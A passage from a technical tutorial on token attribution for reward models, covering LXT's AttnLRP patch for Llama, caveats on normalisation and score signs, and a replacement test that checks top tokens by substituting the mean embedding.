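For AttnLRP, a fresh session replaces the freezing hooks with two lines from LXT, which must run before the model loads:

    from lxt.efficient import monkey_patch
    monkey_patch(modeling_llama, verbose=True)

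`modeling_llama` is the Llama module from transformers. The backward pass and the multiplication by the embeddings stay the same. The sum is a weaker check here because AttnLRP's attributions need not add up to the score. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* describes a slower implementation for debugging, with modified code for Llama 2, T5 and Mixtral.

LXT's developers list Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2 as supported, but warn that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token. This matters for newer reward models built on Qwen 3, such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The developers tested LXT with transformers 4.52.4, a later version than Nadaf used, so separate environments for LXT and reward-lens may be safer.

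The last step in LXT's examples divides every token's relevance by the largest absolute value. The results are then no longer in points, so any comparison with the score has to be made before this step. According to the tutorial, GPT-2 heatmaps can have reversed signs because most of GPT-2's output scores are negative. Reward models can have a similar problem. If a good response scores −10, its contributions must still add up to a negative number. Comparing it with another response to the same prompt makes the signs easier to interpret.

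**Confirm the top tokens by replacement**

    null = rm.model.embed_tokens.weight.mean(dim=0)
    for i in tokens.abs().topk(min(10, tokens.numel())).indices:
        changed = e.detach().clone()
        changed[:, i] = null
        drop = score - rm(inputs_embeds=changed).logits.item()
        print(i.item(), tokens[i].item(), drop)

The loop replaces a token with the vocabulary's average embedding and prints the token's contribution next to the fall in the score. The freezing hooks can stay in place because they affect only gradients, so the attention weights, scales and gates still take new values in each run. The loop should skip the template's markers, especially the one at the position the head reads, because a reward model's input always includes them.

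If the earlier sums were correct, a mismatch here doesn't mean the code is wrong. When a token has a large contribution but replacing it barely changes the score, other tokens may supply the same information. When a token has a small contribution but replacing it changes the score a lot, this suggests that it acts mainly through attention weights or gates, as "Australia" did in the earlier example. Such tokens won't appear in a list of top contributions, so the test should also include some prompt words and a few random tokens. Repeating the test with a real word instead of the average embedding would show how much the result depends on the choice of null token.

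The equivalent test for the top components is the last-token swap described in the previous section. It requires one more cached run, on another response to the same prompt, and a hook that returns the new vector. The last MLP block is a good place to start because the correct result is known in advance when the final norm's scale is held fixed.
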